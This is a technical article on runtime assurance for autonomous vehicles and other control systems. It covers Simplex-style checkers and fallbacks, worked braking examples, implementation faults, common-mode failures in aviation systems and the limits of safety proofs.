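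Frequent stops are a problem, so some designs try to keep the car going. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a car with several complete driving systems, or channels. If one channel's path fails the check, the car follows another's, and it uses the fallback as late and as seldom as possible. In tests with hazardous scenarios, the two-channel version could continue the trip more often than other two-channel designs. Adding a third channel made it safer than any of the two-channel designs. The design still needs a capable fallback, and it can't guarantee that at least one channel will cope in every situation.

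### Company designs

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, calls its scheme primary-guardian-fallback. The primary and the fallback are self-driving systems that can each produce a path. The guardian checks the primary's path but doesn't produce one itself. If it finds a problem, the car follows the fallback's path.

The scheme extends two-out-of-three voting to decisions with many possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, the two methods give the same result. Suppose a camera (the primary), a radar (the guardian) and a lidar (the fallback) each determine whether to brake. If the camera and radar agree, they are the majority. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them. But three systems that estimate the shape of a lane will produce slightly different curves, so there may be no majority. The guardian can still check whether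 the primary's curve is acceptable. The scheme does not check the fallback's answer, however, so it requires separate, strong evidence that the fallback is reliable.

Mobileye also divides perception into a camera-only subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss an object is the product of their separate chances. Two subsystems that each miss one critical object in 10,000 would together miss one in 100 million. Engineers could then confirm each subsystem's rate by testing it on about 30,000 objects without a miss, instead of testing the pair on 300 million. But if something like heavy spray makes both subsystems miss the same object once in a million cases, the true rate is about 100 times the calculated rate. Testing each subsystem separately would not reveal these shared misses.

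Mobileye uses a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for driving decisions. The rules calculate safe distances by assuming the worst behavior from other road users, within limits that regulators can set. Without such limits, a car on a street lined with parked vehicles would have to crawl in case a child ran out. Mobileye's goal of "zero events" covers only accidents caused by the car's own decisions, not those caused by perception errors or by drivers who exceed the assumed limits.

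*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two requirements for the whole car. It must fail no more often than human drivers do, and it must take no unreasonable risks, with the company disclosing which risks it considers unreasonable. These are goals and definitions, and Mobileye's accounts of them include no measured failure rates. Independent work such as *The Safety Shell* supports the general idea of a checked path with a fallback but did not test Mobileye's system.

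NVIDIA pairs a learned driver with a conventional driving system, and Waymo has an onboard layer that validates the paths its learned driver generates. To judge how well any company's checker works, outsiders would need to know how often it rejects safe paths and how often it accepts dangerous ones. They can't infer this from a low crash rate for the whole car, because the learned driver may rarely propose a dangerous path.

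### How can the checker find the obstacles?

In the motorcycle example, the checker worked because its own sensor detected what the doer had missed. If the checker had used the doer's list of obstacles, it would have approved the path. But a checker that needs its own neural network to find obstacles may be as hard to verify as the doer.

One approach, described in Chow, Richmond and colleagues' *Certified Control*, is for the main controller to submit evidence that each action is safe, which a small monitor then checks. For example, the controller could submit lidar readings that show clear road ahead, and the monitor would check that they cover the whole lane without large gaps. This check is much simpler than interpreting the scene. However, the readings must reach the monitor unaltered, or a faulty controller could supply false evidence.

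Another approach is to give the car a second, simpler way to perceive its surroundings. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines several AI perception models by voting and adds a fallback path that uses no AI. The fallback may recognize far less than the AI models do, so its designers have to decide what it must recognize.

### Perception Simplex: asking only whether something is there

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, reduced that task to a minimum. They reviewed official investigations of four fatal crashes involving automated control. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored the person.

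To avoid hitting an object, a car needs to know how far away the object is and which stretch of road it blocks, but not what it is. Height matters only if the car could pass underneath. Engineers need a firm limit only on errors that make the object seem too far away, because those are dangerous, while errors that make it seem too close cause early braking.

The checker uses Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm with no neural network. A lidar sends out laser beams at different angles and measures the distance to whatever each beam hits. The algorithm works upward through the points in each vertical column. The line between two neighboring points is nearly level on a flat road and nearly vertical on the back of a truck. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle.

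Bansal and colleagues worked out which obstacles this step must detect. The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle has to be taller to guarantee detection farther away. If $x$ is its distance and $y$ its height, the step always detects it when

$$y \ge kx + c,$$

where $k$ and $c$ depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For a given minimum height, this gives the distance at which detection is certain. Subtracting a safety margin leaves the distance $D$ available for stopping. If the car brakes at rate $a$ after a delay $L$, the highest safe speed is

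$$v_{max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL.$$

In the team's simulation, with obstacles 0.75 meters high, braking of 7.5 meters per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 meters per second, or about 64 kilometers per hour. At that speed the car needs only 21 meters to stop, although the lidar's range is 100 meters. The assumed delay is too short, because the team's worst-case measurements for detecting the obstacle and responding add up to 0.048 seconds. Using that figure would lower the limit slightly, to 17.4 meters per second.

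The team tested the design in two ways. First, they ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public Waymo dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labeled obstacles that posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the method to apply. The algorithm detected 7,402 by the automatic criteria. The team examined the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or in the wrong place, and in ten the algorithm had divided one vehicle into pieces. This is good evidence for clear weather, but many of the labels mark the same object in successive frames, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

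The second test consisted of 2,400 simulated runs toward a stopped vehicle, with Baidu's Apollo 5.0 driving software as the doer. In a third of the runs, the team removed the vehicle from the doer's list of obstacles. In another third, the car braked fully from the start, to show the best that braking could achieve. At starting speeds below the limit, the checker's results matched those of immediate braking, though some runs still ended in a collision because the car started too close to stop. Above the limit, more runs ended in a collision with the checker than with immediate braking.

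The guarantee is narrow:

- It covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a car crossing the road.
- The analysis covers the separation of road from obstacles, but not the later steps that filter out noise and group the points.
- Bad weather shortens the lidar's range. By the team's rule of thumb, haze reduces it tenfold, which would lower the simulated car's limit to about 12 meters per second. Dense fog reduces it a hundredfold, to 1 meter. The lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 meters away, so the method would not work at all.
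- The checker intervenes only when the doer has missed an obstacle. If a deer jumps into the road and the doer detects it, the checker leaves the response to the doer, even if the car then hits the deer. This may be right when swerving would cause a worse crash, but it means that the doer is still safety-critical.

### Synergistic Simplex: letting the two parts cooperate

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a parked vehicle beside the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the trusted and learned parts exchange information to reduce such braking.

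In one line of research, when the doer proposes an unsafe action, the checker sends back the constraint it broke, such as the position of an obstacle, and the doer proposes another action. The car follows the new proposal only if it passes the same check, and otherwise brakes. This preserves safety as long as the check ensures that the new action keeps the car in its recoverable region.

The checker, in turn, uses some of the doer's results, which safety designs normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues allow this only for functions independent of the one being checked, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Their checker uses the doer's lane detection to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighboring lane and ignores obstacles elsewhere.

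In simulation, they made the doer miss a parked obstacle and ran each design ten times:

| Design | Obstacle in lane: collisions | Obstacle in lane: routes completed | Obstacle beside lane: routes completed | Time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With lane information | 0 | 0 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

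The lane information prevented most of the unnecessary stops, but the car was still much slower than with the learned driver alone. The driving model in this test couldn't accept constraints from the checker, so the team tested that link with a different planner in a different simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes began to change lanes before the checker had to brake. Nobody has yet tested both links together.

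Bansal and colleagues prove that the checker can use lane information and keep its original guarantee if lane detection is correct. They argue that the car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But relying on lane detection adds risk when both lane and obstacle detection fail. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 10% of the time, and a missed obstacle always does unless the checker intervenes. If a lane error leads the checker to dismiss the obstacle half the time, their formula gives a 55% chance of a crash when both fail, compared with 10% for Perception Simplex.

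How much this matters depends on how often both fail together. In the tested system, one neural network detects both lanes and obstacles. Neither result feeds into the other, so they meet the definition of independence, but a fault in a shared part of the network could corrupt both.

### Can the car still finish its trip?

A path can be free of collisions and still ruin the trip. A delivery car might skip a required stop, enter a restricted area or take a detour that leaves too little fuel. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, check for this before the car carries out a command. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and accepts the command only if every predicted state meets two conditions:

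- the car keeps a safe distance from other vehicles and the edge of the road;
- it can still reach the remaining checkpoints and its goal within its fuel budget, without entering a restricted area.

Otherwise the car slows down and follows its lane. Tsai and Hariri inserted faulty commands into a highway simulator and ran each method 108 times:

| Method | Trips completed | Rate of detecting mission faults |
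|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, checking only driving safety | 44% | 0% |
| Mission monitor that checks only the current state | 44% | 41% |
| Mission monitor that predicts ahead | 73% | 59% |

The monitor without prediction detected many faults but didn't increase the number of completed trips, because it often detected them too late for the car to recover. With the predictive monitor, the car completed 52% of trips when the monitor predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four, with almost no further gain beyond that. In a smaller test with a learned driver, with 36 runs per method, the predictive monitor raised the completion rate from 28% to 75%.

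The inserted faults were of the same three kinds that the monitor checks for, so other planning errors could be harder to detect. The fallback was a bigger weakness, because it activated in all 30 of the predictive monitor's failed runs but did not save the trip, and 24 of those runs also failed on basic driving safety. Slowing down in the lane can't take a car back to a checkpoint it has passed, and in dense traffic it may not keep the car safe.

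## How can an implementation fail when its design has been proved safe?

A safety proof for a switching rule applies to a model of the machine and its controllers. The real system also has processors, wires and an operating system, and faults there can break the proof's assumption that the switching logic acts on time. In Desai and colleagues' drone simulations, for example, the logic switched correctly before all 34 crashes, but the backup program ran too late.

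Published accounts of such faults in Simplex systems are rare and mostly concern prototypes. Some of the best-documented cases come from ordinary redundant systems.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves out

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, prove a general safety rule in PVS, a theorem prover. Let $S$ be the safety requirement, $M$ the condition that the monitor checks at least every $\tau$ seconds, and $G$ a condition from which the backup works. Engineers have to prove three things about their own system:

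1. At the start, $S$ is true, and so is $M$ or $G$.
2. While the primary runs, $S$ stays true, and if $M$ becomes false, $G$ is true when the backup takes over.
3. Starting from $G$, the backup keeps $S$ true however long it runs.

The rule then guarantees that $S$ is always true. The team applied it to a vehicle that starts from rest and must never cross a line at distance $L$. The primary can accelerate at any rate up to $A$, and the backup brakes at $A$. While working on the proof, the team discovered that the time between checks can be at most $\tau = \sqrt{L/A}$. If $L$ is 100 meters and $A$ is 4 meters per second squared, $\tau$ is 5 seconds. In that time the vehicle can travel 50 meters and reach 20 meters per second, and it needs the other 50 meters to stop.

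The proof does not cover the monitor's code, the processor that has to run it on time, or the sensors. Slagel and colleagues explicitly set aside the difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in industry. They also do not specify when the primary controller regains control. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* adds a proved rule for returning control and applies the framework to three drone examples.

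Engineers can also introduce an error when they copy a proved condition into code. In one of the drone examples, a drone follows another and must brake before the gap gets too small. Suppose it is closing at 10 meters per second, can brake at 5 meters per second squared, and has a monitor that checks once a second. The gap may shrink by 10 meters before the next check and by 10 more while the drone brakes, so the backup must take over with at least 20 meters to spare. The formula printed in the paper gives 7.5 meters because it counts the wait for the next check as braking time. A monitor programmed from that formula would be unsafe. NASA's published proof files are a safer source, since PVS should reject a wrong condition.

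Generating code automatically from a verified design avoids the need to translate the design into code by hand. In *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture*, Bak (2009) used a model checker to verify the switching logic in an industrial case study, then generated hardware code from that logic.

### Late decisions and old data

In the earlier switching example, a car passes the check 43.3 meters from a wall, and the primary then accelerates it at 3 meters per second squared. At the next decision the car is 41.3 meters away, moving at 20.3 meters per second. If the backup immediately brakes at 5 meters per second squared, the car just stops in time.

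Suppose an overloaded processor delays the braking by 0.3 seconds, and the primary keeps accelerating. The car travels another 6.2 meters and reaches 21.2 meters per second, with 35.1 meters left. It hits the wall at

$$\sqrt{21.2^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 35.1} \approx 9.9 \text{ meters per second,}$$

or about 36 kilometers per hour. Even a much shorter delay causes a crash:

| Delay in braking | Result | Takeover distance that allows for the delay |
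|---|---|---|
| None | Stops 8 cm from the wall | 43.2 m |
| 0.1 s | Hits the wall at 5.7 m/s | 46.5 m |
| 0.2 s | Hits the wall at 8.1 m/s | 49.8 m |
| 0.3 s | Hits the wall at 9.9 m/s | 53.2 m |

The switching rule therefore has to allow for the longest possible delay, and allowing for 0.3 seconds means switching to the backup 10 meters earlier. A separate timer can also send the backup's command whenever a decision misses its deadline.

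Old data has a similar effect. If a position reading is 0.2 seconds old, the car is about 4 meters closer to the wall than the reading indicates. A frozen reading is worse, because the same safe value passes the check every time while the car drives into the wall. The defense is to time-stamp each reading, calculate how far the machine may have moved since then, and switch to the backup if the reading is too old. The backup must then be able to work without that sensor.

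### A primary that uses up the computer's time

The 1995 Simplex design gave its safety unit higher priority so that a program stuck in a loop could not keep it from running. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, also make the backup's command the default:

1. The backup runs first and writes its command to the memory that feeds the actuators.
2. The primary computes its own command.
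3. The switching logic runs last and replaces the backup's command if the primary's is safe.

If the primary never finishes, the third step never happens, and the actuators carry out the backup's command.

This order doesn't help if the operating system crashes and stops the backup too. Abdi and colleagues add a *watchdog*, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless software resets it in time. The software resets the timer only if the safety tasks have finished on schedule. After a restart, the computer reloads all its software from read-only memory and repeats any interrupted tasks.

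The schedule needs spare time for restarts. In one example, three tasks share a processor. The first needs 1 unit of processor time every 3 units, the second needs 2 every 8, and the third needs 4 every 22. Without a restart, the third task finishes at time 12. A restart just before time 10 wipes out the unfinished work of all three. That leaves 12 units before the third task's deadline at time 22, but the tasks need 13, so the third task finishes late even if the restart itself takes no time.

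Abdi and colleagues assume that faults can stop the safety tasks from producing output but cannot change that output. The watchdog would not detect a backup that sent a wrong command on time. *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) describes hardware and software designed together to keep the system operating despite faults in the operating system or the main processor. A hypervisor offers some of this isolation from faults on a single computer.

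### Paths around the switch

A second connection from the primary to the motors would obviously defeat the switch. A shared piece of data can do so less visibly. Crenshaw, Gunter and colleagues (2007), in *The Simplex Reference Model*, developed a way of describing systems that helps engineers stop faults from spreading between components. Their model has four parts:

- the physical machine and its surroundings;
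- the computer that controls it;
- a *domain model*, which estimates the machine's state;
- the safety requirements.

Treating the estimate as a separate part matters because both controllers and the switching logic may rely on it. For example, if the primary controller gives the estimator a wrong speed, the same error can reach the backup controller and the switching logic.

Standard software design patterns can also spread faults. In a case study of a laboratory's control software, Crenshaw found that the proxy pattern led to failure of the whole system, while the filter pattern made the software more robust against late and lost messages.

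In *Static Analysis to Enforce Safe Value Flow in Embedded Control Systems*, Kowshik, Rosu and Sha (2006) present a tool that checks software before it runs, finding places where critical code uses a value from shared memory that a less trusted component may have written and no monitor has checked. It found such dependencies in three prototype systems, with a few false alarms.

A command can also change after the check. Suppose the switching logic reads "brake gently" from shared memory and approves it. If the primary replaces it with "full throttle" before the switch reads the memory, the unchecked command reaches the motors. To prevent this, the system can copy the command into memory that the primary cannot change, then check and send that copy. This matters in designs that follow ASTM F3269, where the monitor receives a copy of the primary's output but the switch receives the output directly.

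### Bad handovers

Many controllers add up their past errors. A speed controller, for example, often does this to correct for a steady headwind. While the primary is in control, the backup's commands have no effect, so its sum of errors can become very large.

Suppose a car must not exceed 22 meters per second, and its backup controller aims for 20. The primary controller drives at 18 for a minute, then accelerates until the backup has to take over. By then the backup has accumulated an error of about 2 × 60 = 120 meters. If it adds 0.05 meters per second squared of acceleration for each meter, the accumulated error alone adds 6 meters per second squared to its acceleration command, twice what the car can produce. The backup may therefore apply full throttle when it should be slowing the car down.

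A proof that assumed the backup controller's sum of past errors starts at zero would not cover a takeover where it starts at some other value. Engineers can reset the sum when the backup takes over, or continually adjust it to match the commands that reach the actuators. They can also treat the sum as a state variable when they compute the recoverable region. The original Simplex designs avoid the problem because their control law, $u = Kx$, depends only on the current state.

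Rapid alternation between controllers can weaken the backup. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to reach full pressure, but the backup keeps control for only 0.1 seconds at a time. The backup then never brakes fully, although the switching check relies on full braking. Hysteresis or a minimum time under the backup prevents this, but the takeover distance must still allow for the time the brakes take to build pressure.

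### A backup with the same defect

A shared defect can disable a backup, as happened in two well-documented incidents involving redundant systems that did not use Simplex. On August 28, 2023, the UK's system for processing flight plans failed, affecting more than 700,000 passengers and others. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included the code DVL, which can mean Devil's Lake in North Dakota or Deauville in France. The software matched the code to the wrong place and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it.

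The primary system shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to air traffic controllers. The secondary took over, processed the same flight plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but ran the same software on the same kind of hardware. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 normally handled at busy times.

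The software had processed over 15 million plans before the defect appeared. The specification covered duplicate codes, but the programmers had missed that requirement. The operator said that the secondary was mainly there for hardware failures and that running different software on it would have been expensive. The review panel concluded that the system should have been better at isolating data that could stop it. In a Simplex system, the backup should likewise not depend on the input that has just disabled the primary.

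In the other incident, a China Airlines Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight computers while landing in Taipei on June 14, 2020. Each computer had a command channel and a monitor channel, which calculated the same orders and compared them. According to ASN, an aviation accident database, the channels were out of sync. When the pilot moved the pedals at touchdown, the two rudder orders in the first computer differed by more than the limit, and that computer failed. Control passed to the second computer and then the third, and both failed for the same reason.

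The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) report in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that the software had supported 8.7 million flight cycles without another such event. The monitors had disabled computers that could otherwise have continued working. A Simplex system with several backups could lose them in the same way if its monitor compared readings taken at different times.

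Writing different software for the same task reduces the risk of shared faults but doesn't remove it. Ashmore and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 students wrote programs to the same requirements, and the programs shared more faults than they would have if they had failed independently. In another experiment, recovery blocks in a naval command system handled 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%. The researchers thought their prototype recovery mechanism had limited the result, so the code that performs the fallback can also be a weak point.

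An older version of the primary can serve as a backup that differs from it, unless the new version fixed a safety defect. Even a backup written from scratch may share a library, a sensor driver or a mistaken requirement with the primary. Engineers need to list everything the two share, then verify or replace it.

### Restarting after an attack

An attacker can disable the primary and the backup together. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues, 2022) uses one mathematical framework to describe both Simplex and designs that restart after an attack. Simplex assumes that a sound backup takes over immediately, whereas in the restarting designs the attacker can control the machine for a short time, until the system restores clean software.

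Let $h$ be the machine's safety margin, which is zero at the edge of the safe set. Suppose the margin is at least $c$ when the attack begins, and that attack and recovery together last at most $N$ cycles of length $\delta$. The machine stays safe during that time if every possible command satisfies

$$\dot{h} \ge -\frac{c}{N\delta}.$$

For the car near the wall, 0.3 seconds of full throttle from a hostile controller would use up about 10 meters of spare stopping distance, the same as a 0.3-second delay in braking.

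One such design, BFT++, gives its backup the same inputs as the other controllers, but slightly later. Engineers build the other controllers to crash when someone exploits them. When one crashes, the system discards the delayed inputs before they can affect the backup, then uses the backup to restore the others. A similar delay could have let the UK's secondary system discard the flight plan that stopped the primary.

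Niu and colleagues simulated repeated attacks on a Boeing 747 whose controller runs 20 times a second. With redundant controllers, the aircraft's turning rate exceeded its limit for four cycles. Without them, each recovery took longer and the rate exceeded its limit for ten cycles. They still count both cases as safe because the total excess stayed within a set budget. This guarantee is weaker than the usual Simplex one, which allows no violations, although the budget can also be set to zero.

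Other designs act before an attacker crashes anything. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017), an isolated timer forces the computer to restart. The backup then runs with all outside connections disabled while trusted software calculates when the next restart must happen. If the machine is too close to danger, the backup stays in control until there is enough margin. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) instead uses a separate trusted processor that monitors how long programs take to run and can detect an intrusion within 0.6 microseconds.

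Restarting removes the intruder's software but not the weakness that let the intruder in. Niu and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if successive attacks are far enough apart for the machine to regain its safety margin.

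## What does the guarantee cover, and what does it leave unprotected?

A runtime assurance system can work as designed and still fail to prevent an accident, because its guarantee is conditional. The switching proof assumes, among other things, a safe starting state, a correct model, limited disturbances and an accurate estimate of the state. In practice, the safety rule must also cover the harm that people want to prevent, and the primary controller must have no way to reach the actuators except through the switch.

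### Starting too close

Suppose someone turns the system on when a car is 35 meters from a wall and moving at 20 meters per second. Braking at 5 meters per second squared, the car needs 40 meters to stop. The backup takes over at once, but the car still hits the wall at about 7 meters per second.

An obstacle that appears suddenly creates the same problem. For example, another car may cut in too close, or the car ahead may swerve and reveal a much slower one (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*).

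Some designs can check this premise. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that searches for a safe continuation of each command. If the filter lets the first command through unchanged, it has found such a continuation, and the proof covers every later step, but it doesn't apply if the filter intervenes at the first step.

### Weaker brakes than the model assumes

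In the worst case of the switching example, the same car passes the check 43.2 meters from the wall, and the backup takes over when the car is 41.2 meters away and moving at 20.3 meters per second. That is just enough room to stop if the brakes can slow the car by 5 meters per second every second.

Now suppose the road is wet and allows only 4. The car needs 51.5 meters to stop, so it hits the wall at

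$$\sqrt{20.3^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 41.2} \approx 9.1 \text{ meters per second,}$$

or about 33 kilometers per hour. The logic made no mistake according to its model. Engineers can prevent the crash by assuming weaker brakes from the start, but the primary then loses control earlier on every road:

| Braking the road allows | Result if the model assumes 5 m/s² | Takeover distance if the model is right |
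|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | Stops just short of the wall | 43.2 m |
| 4 m/s² | Hits the wall at 9.1 m/s | 53.5 m |
| 3 m/s² | Hits the wall at 12.8 m/s | 70.7 m |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | Hits the wall at 18.2 m/s | 208 m |

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) reports a similar error on a real truck. A safety filter had to keep the truck a minimum distance behind another vehicle, with the distance depending on both speeds. The filter maintained this distance in simulation when the vehicle ahead braked hard, but on the road the truck consistently got too close because its engine and brakes lagged behind the filter's commands. The truck's actual acceleration differed from the commanded acceleration by up to about 4 meters per second squared.

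The researchers treated the lag as a disturbance and made the barrier condition stricter:

$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h + \frac{\lVert \nabla h \, G \rVert^2}{\epsilon(h)}, \qquad \epsilon(h) = \epsilon_0 e^{\lambda h}.$$

Here $h$ is the spare distance beyond the minimum, and $\nabla h \, G$ is how strongly the command affects it. The new term requires a stronger correction. If $\lambda$ is positive, $\epsilon$ shrinks as the truck nears the minimum distance, so most of the extra correction applies there.

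The team tried nine settings, with three runs each, and the truck kept to the rule with five of them. These are some of the results:

| Setting ($\epsilon_0$, $\lambda$) | Largest violation the proof allows | Smallest spare distance in the tests | Added following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0 | 40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 4, 0 | 202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.8, 0.25 | 7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
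| 0.5, 0.4 | 4.4 m | 0.35 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3.8 m | −1.3 m (rule broken) | 2.2 m |

The truck's intended following distance was 25 meters, so the first setting doubled it. The fourth setting added less than 5 meters, and the truck still obeyed the rule. But the proof for that setting guarantees only that the truck will come no more than 4.4 meters too close, so the evidence that it obeys the original rule comes from three runs of one braking event.

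Safety margins for the worst road conditions can make a vehicle useless. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following distances for a car at 25 meters per second with the formula from Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If the car can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is the acceleration of gravity) and the car ahead can brake at no more than 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 meters. If the following car may be on ice that allows only 0.05 g, and the car ahead may stop almost instantly, the distance is 727 meters.

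### RSimplex: when damage changes the machine

Robust margins cover errors that engineers anticipated. Physical damage can make the old model wrong by much more, for example when a damaged wheel adds friction. RSimplex, which Wang and colleagues published in 2018, adds a monitor for such changes and a backup that compensates for them. It describes the machine as

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + f,$$

where $f$ is everything the linear model leaves out. The system then works as follows:

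1. The monitor compares the machine's motion with what the model predicts for the command actually sent. The difference is an estimate of $f$, which the monitor smooths to remove rapid changes.
2. The backup takes over if this estimate exceeds what ordinary model errors could produce, or if the state is about to leave the recoverable region.
3. The backup applies its usual control law, $u = Kx$, and subtracts a correction for the estimated error.

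Suppose a cart should gain 2 meters per second every second but gains only 1.2, a discrepancy of 0.8. If ordinary errors can explain at most 0.3, the backup takes over, even if the cart is still far from any limit. A bad command from the primary doesn't affect the estimate, because the monitor accounts for the command.

Allowing for damage to the machine makes the recoverable region smaller. Wang and colleagues prove that the backup keeps the damaged machine within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the path that an ideal machine would follow. The switching logic therefore uses an ellipsoid that is smaller by $\varepsilon$ on every side. The more damage engineers allow for, the larger $\varepsilon$ gets, and eventually no region is left.

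In 5,000 simulated runs of an aircraft's pitching motion, the monitor detected the physical failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of cases. The monitor missed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times a second, because the smoothing removed it. The region check would still trigger the backup, but recovery would take longer.

RSimplex also assumes that engineers know limits on how much damage can change the machine's behavior, that failures do not follow one another too quickly, and that the sensors and actuators keep working. It would be little help to the car on the wet road, because weak brakes cause no discrepancy for the monitor to detect while the car holds its speed. Koopman and colleagues suggest that vehicles might occasionally apply their brakes to check them. More generally, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. A car may follow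 its path closely for months without testing the model's assumptions about emergency braking.

### Disturbances and measurements without firm limits

Engineers often set the limit on a disturbance, such as wind, from past measurements. The proof doesn't cover gusts above that limit. If such gusts occur once in 1,000 flight hours, engineers would need separate evidence that the aircraft survives all but one in a million of them to show that they cause an accident at most once in a billion hours. Koopman and colleagues object to calling a value the "worst case" when it is only probably the worst, because this hides the remaining risk.

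Errors in the measured state have a similar effect. If the car's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 3 meters, the backup takes control 3 meters too late and the car hits the wall at about 5.5 meters per second. Designers can build a margin for this error into the switching logic if they know how large the error can be. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a filter that relies on the same camera stream or map as the planner can fail along with the planner when that input is corrupted.

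*GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a filter for systems whose camera images an attacker may have altered. The filter works out all the states the machine might be in, then looks for a command that is safe in every one. Its proof requires the true starting state to be safe and the possible error to be small enough for such a command to exist. For example, if a drone can't tell whether it is just left or just right of a pole, steering left may be safe in one case and cause a crash in the other. The system has to check this error condition while it runs, because the effect of an altered image depends on the image.

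### A wrong rule and a way around the switch

A proof can look just as convincing when it is about the wrong rule. Koopman and colleagues checked the original formula for safe following distance and found that it compared where the two cars would stop, but not where they would be before then.

Suppose one car is moving at 20 meters per second and can brake at 8 meters per second squared, while the car ahead is moving at 10 and brakes at 2. Each needs 25 meters to stop, so if reaction time is ignored, the formula requires no gap between them. But the faster car closes in by 8.3 meters before their speeds match, so it hits the other car if the gap is smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel supported, added a term for such cases.

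The last premise, that the primary has no way around the switch, can fail even if no extra wiring bypasses the switch. Wan and colleagues describe a checker that skips its test when the primary reports high confidence. A faulty primary could report high confidence every time and so never be checked. Letting the primary rule out some permitted commands is harmless, because this can only shrink the set of permitted commands.

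### When is safety independent of the primary controller?

Many learned planners propose again when a checker rejects a proposal, or generate dozens of proposals and use one that passes. Wan and colleagues show that the risk can then depend on the planner, even if the checker is reliable on each proposal separately.

Suppose a checker uses noisy measurements and wrongly accepts any particular unsafe proposal 5% of the time. The machine is in a state where every proposal is unsafe. If the checker's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ proposals gets through is

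$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n.$$

Suppose a checker has a 0.05 chance of accepting any given unsafe proposal, and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one unsafe proposal gets through is 0.05 after one proposal, 0.40 after 10 and 0.92 after 50. Repeated proposals raise the risk this way even if the planner isn't designed to defeat the checker. If the checker's errors always occur together, so that it accepts either all of the unsafe proposals or none, further attempts add no risk. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, and one of 20 proposals is certain to get through. Real checkers probably fall between these extremes.

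The solution is to certify the whole set of permitted commands instead of testing each proposal, by limiting the probability that the set contains any unsafe command. If that probability is 5% at some decision, the risk is at most 5% even if the planner makes a million proposals, because an unsafe command can get through only if the set contains one. Wan and colleagues prove that this probability equals the risk with the worst possible primary controller, even one that knows the machine's true state and every measurement error.

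One way to build the set is to start from $C$, the set of all states that the measurements leave possible, and permit only the commands that are safe in all of them:

$$A_{permitted} = \bigcap_{x \in C} A_{safe}(x).$$

Suppose the car's sensor measures the distance to the wall as 44 meters, give or take 1 meter. At 44 meters, the switching rule would allow full throttle, an acceleration of 3 meters per second squared. At 43 meters, it would allow only about 2.4. Because the wall could be that close, the permitted set of commands stops at about 2.4. A more precise sensor would allow a wider range of commands.

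$C$ has to cover the whole state at once. If engineers give each of 13 independent quantities a range that contains its true value 95% of the time, all 13 ranges contain their true values at the same time only about 51% of the time.

Over a whole run, the probability of breaking the safety rule is then at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

- $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state is ever outside $C$.
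- $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that, at decision $t$, the checker permits a command that is not safe for every state in $C$.
- $\eta$ is the risk left over from the design, such as a backup that sometimes fails.

Engineers can reduce $\varepsilon_t$ to zero by calculating the set exactly instead of testing random samples. Bounding the estimation error over the whole run, rather than separately at each decision, also helps. If the bound had a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each decision, ten decisions a second could add up to a 3.6% risk per hour.

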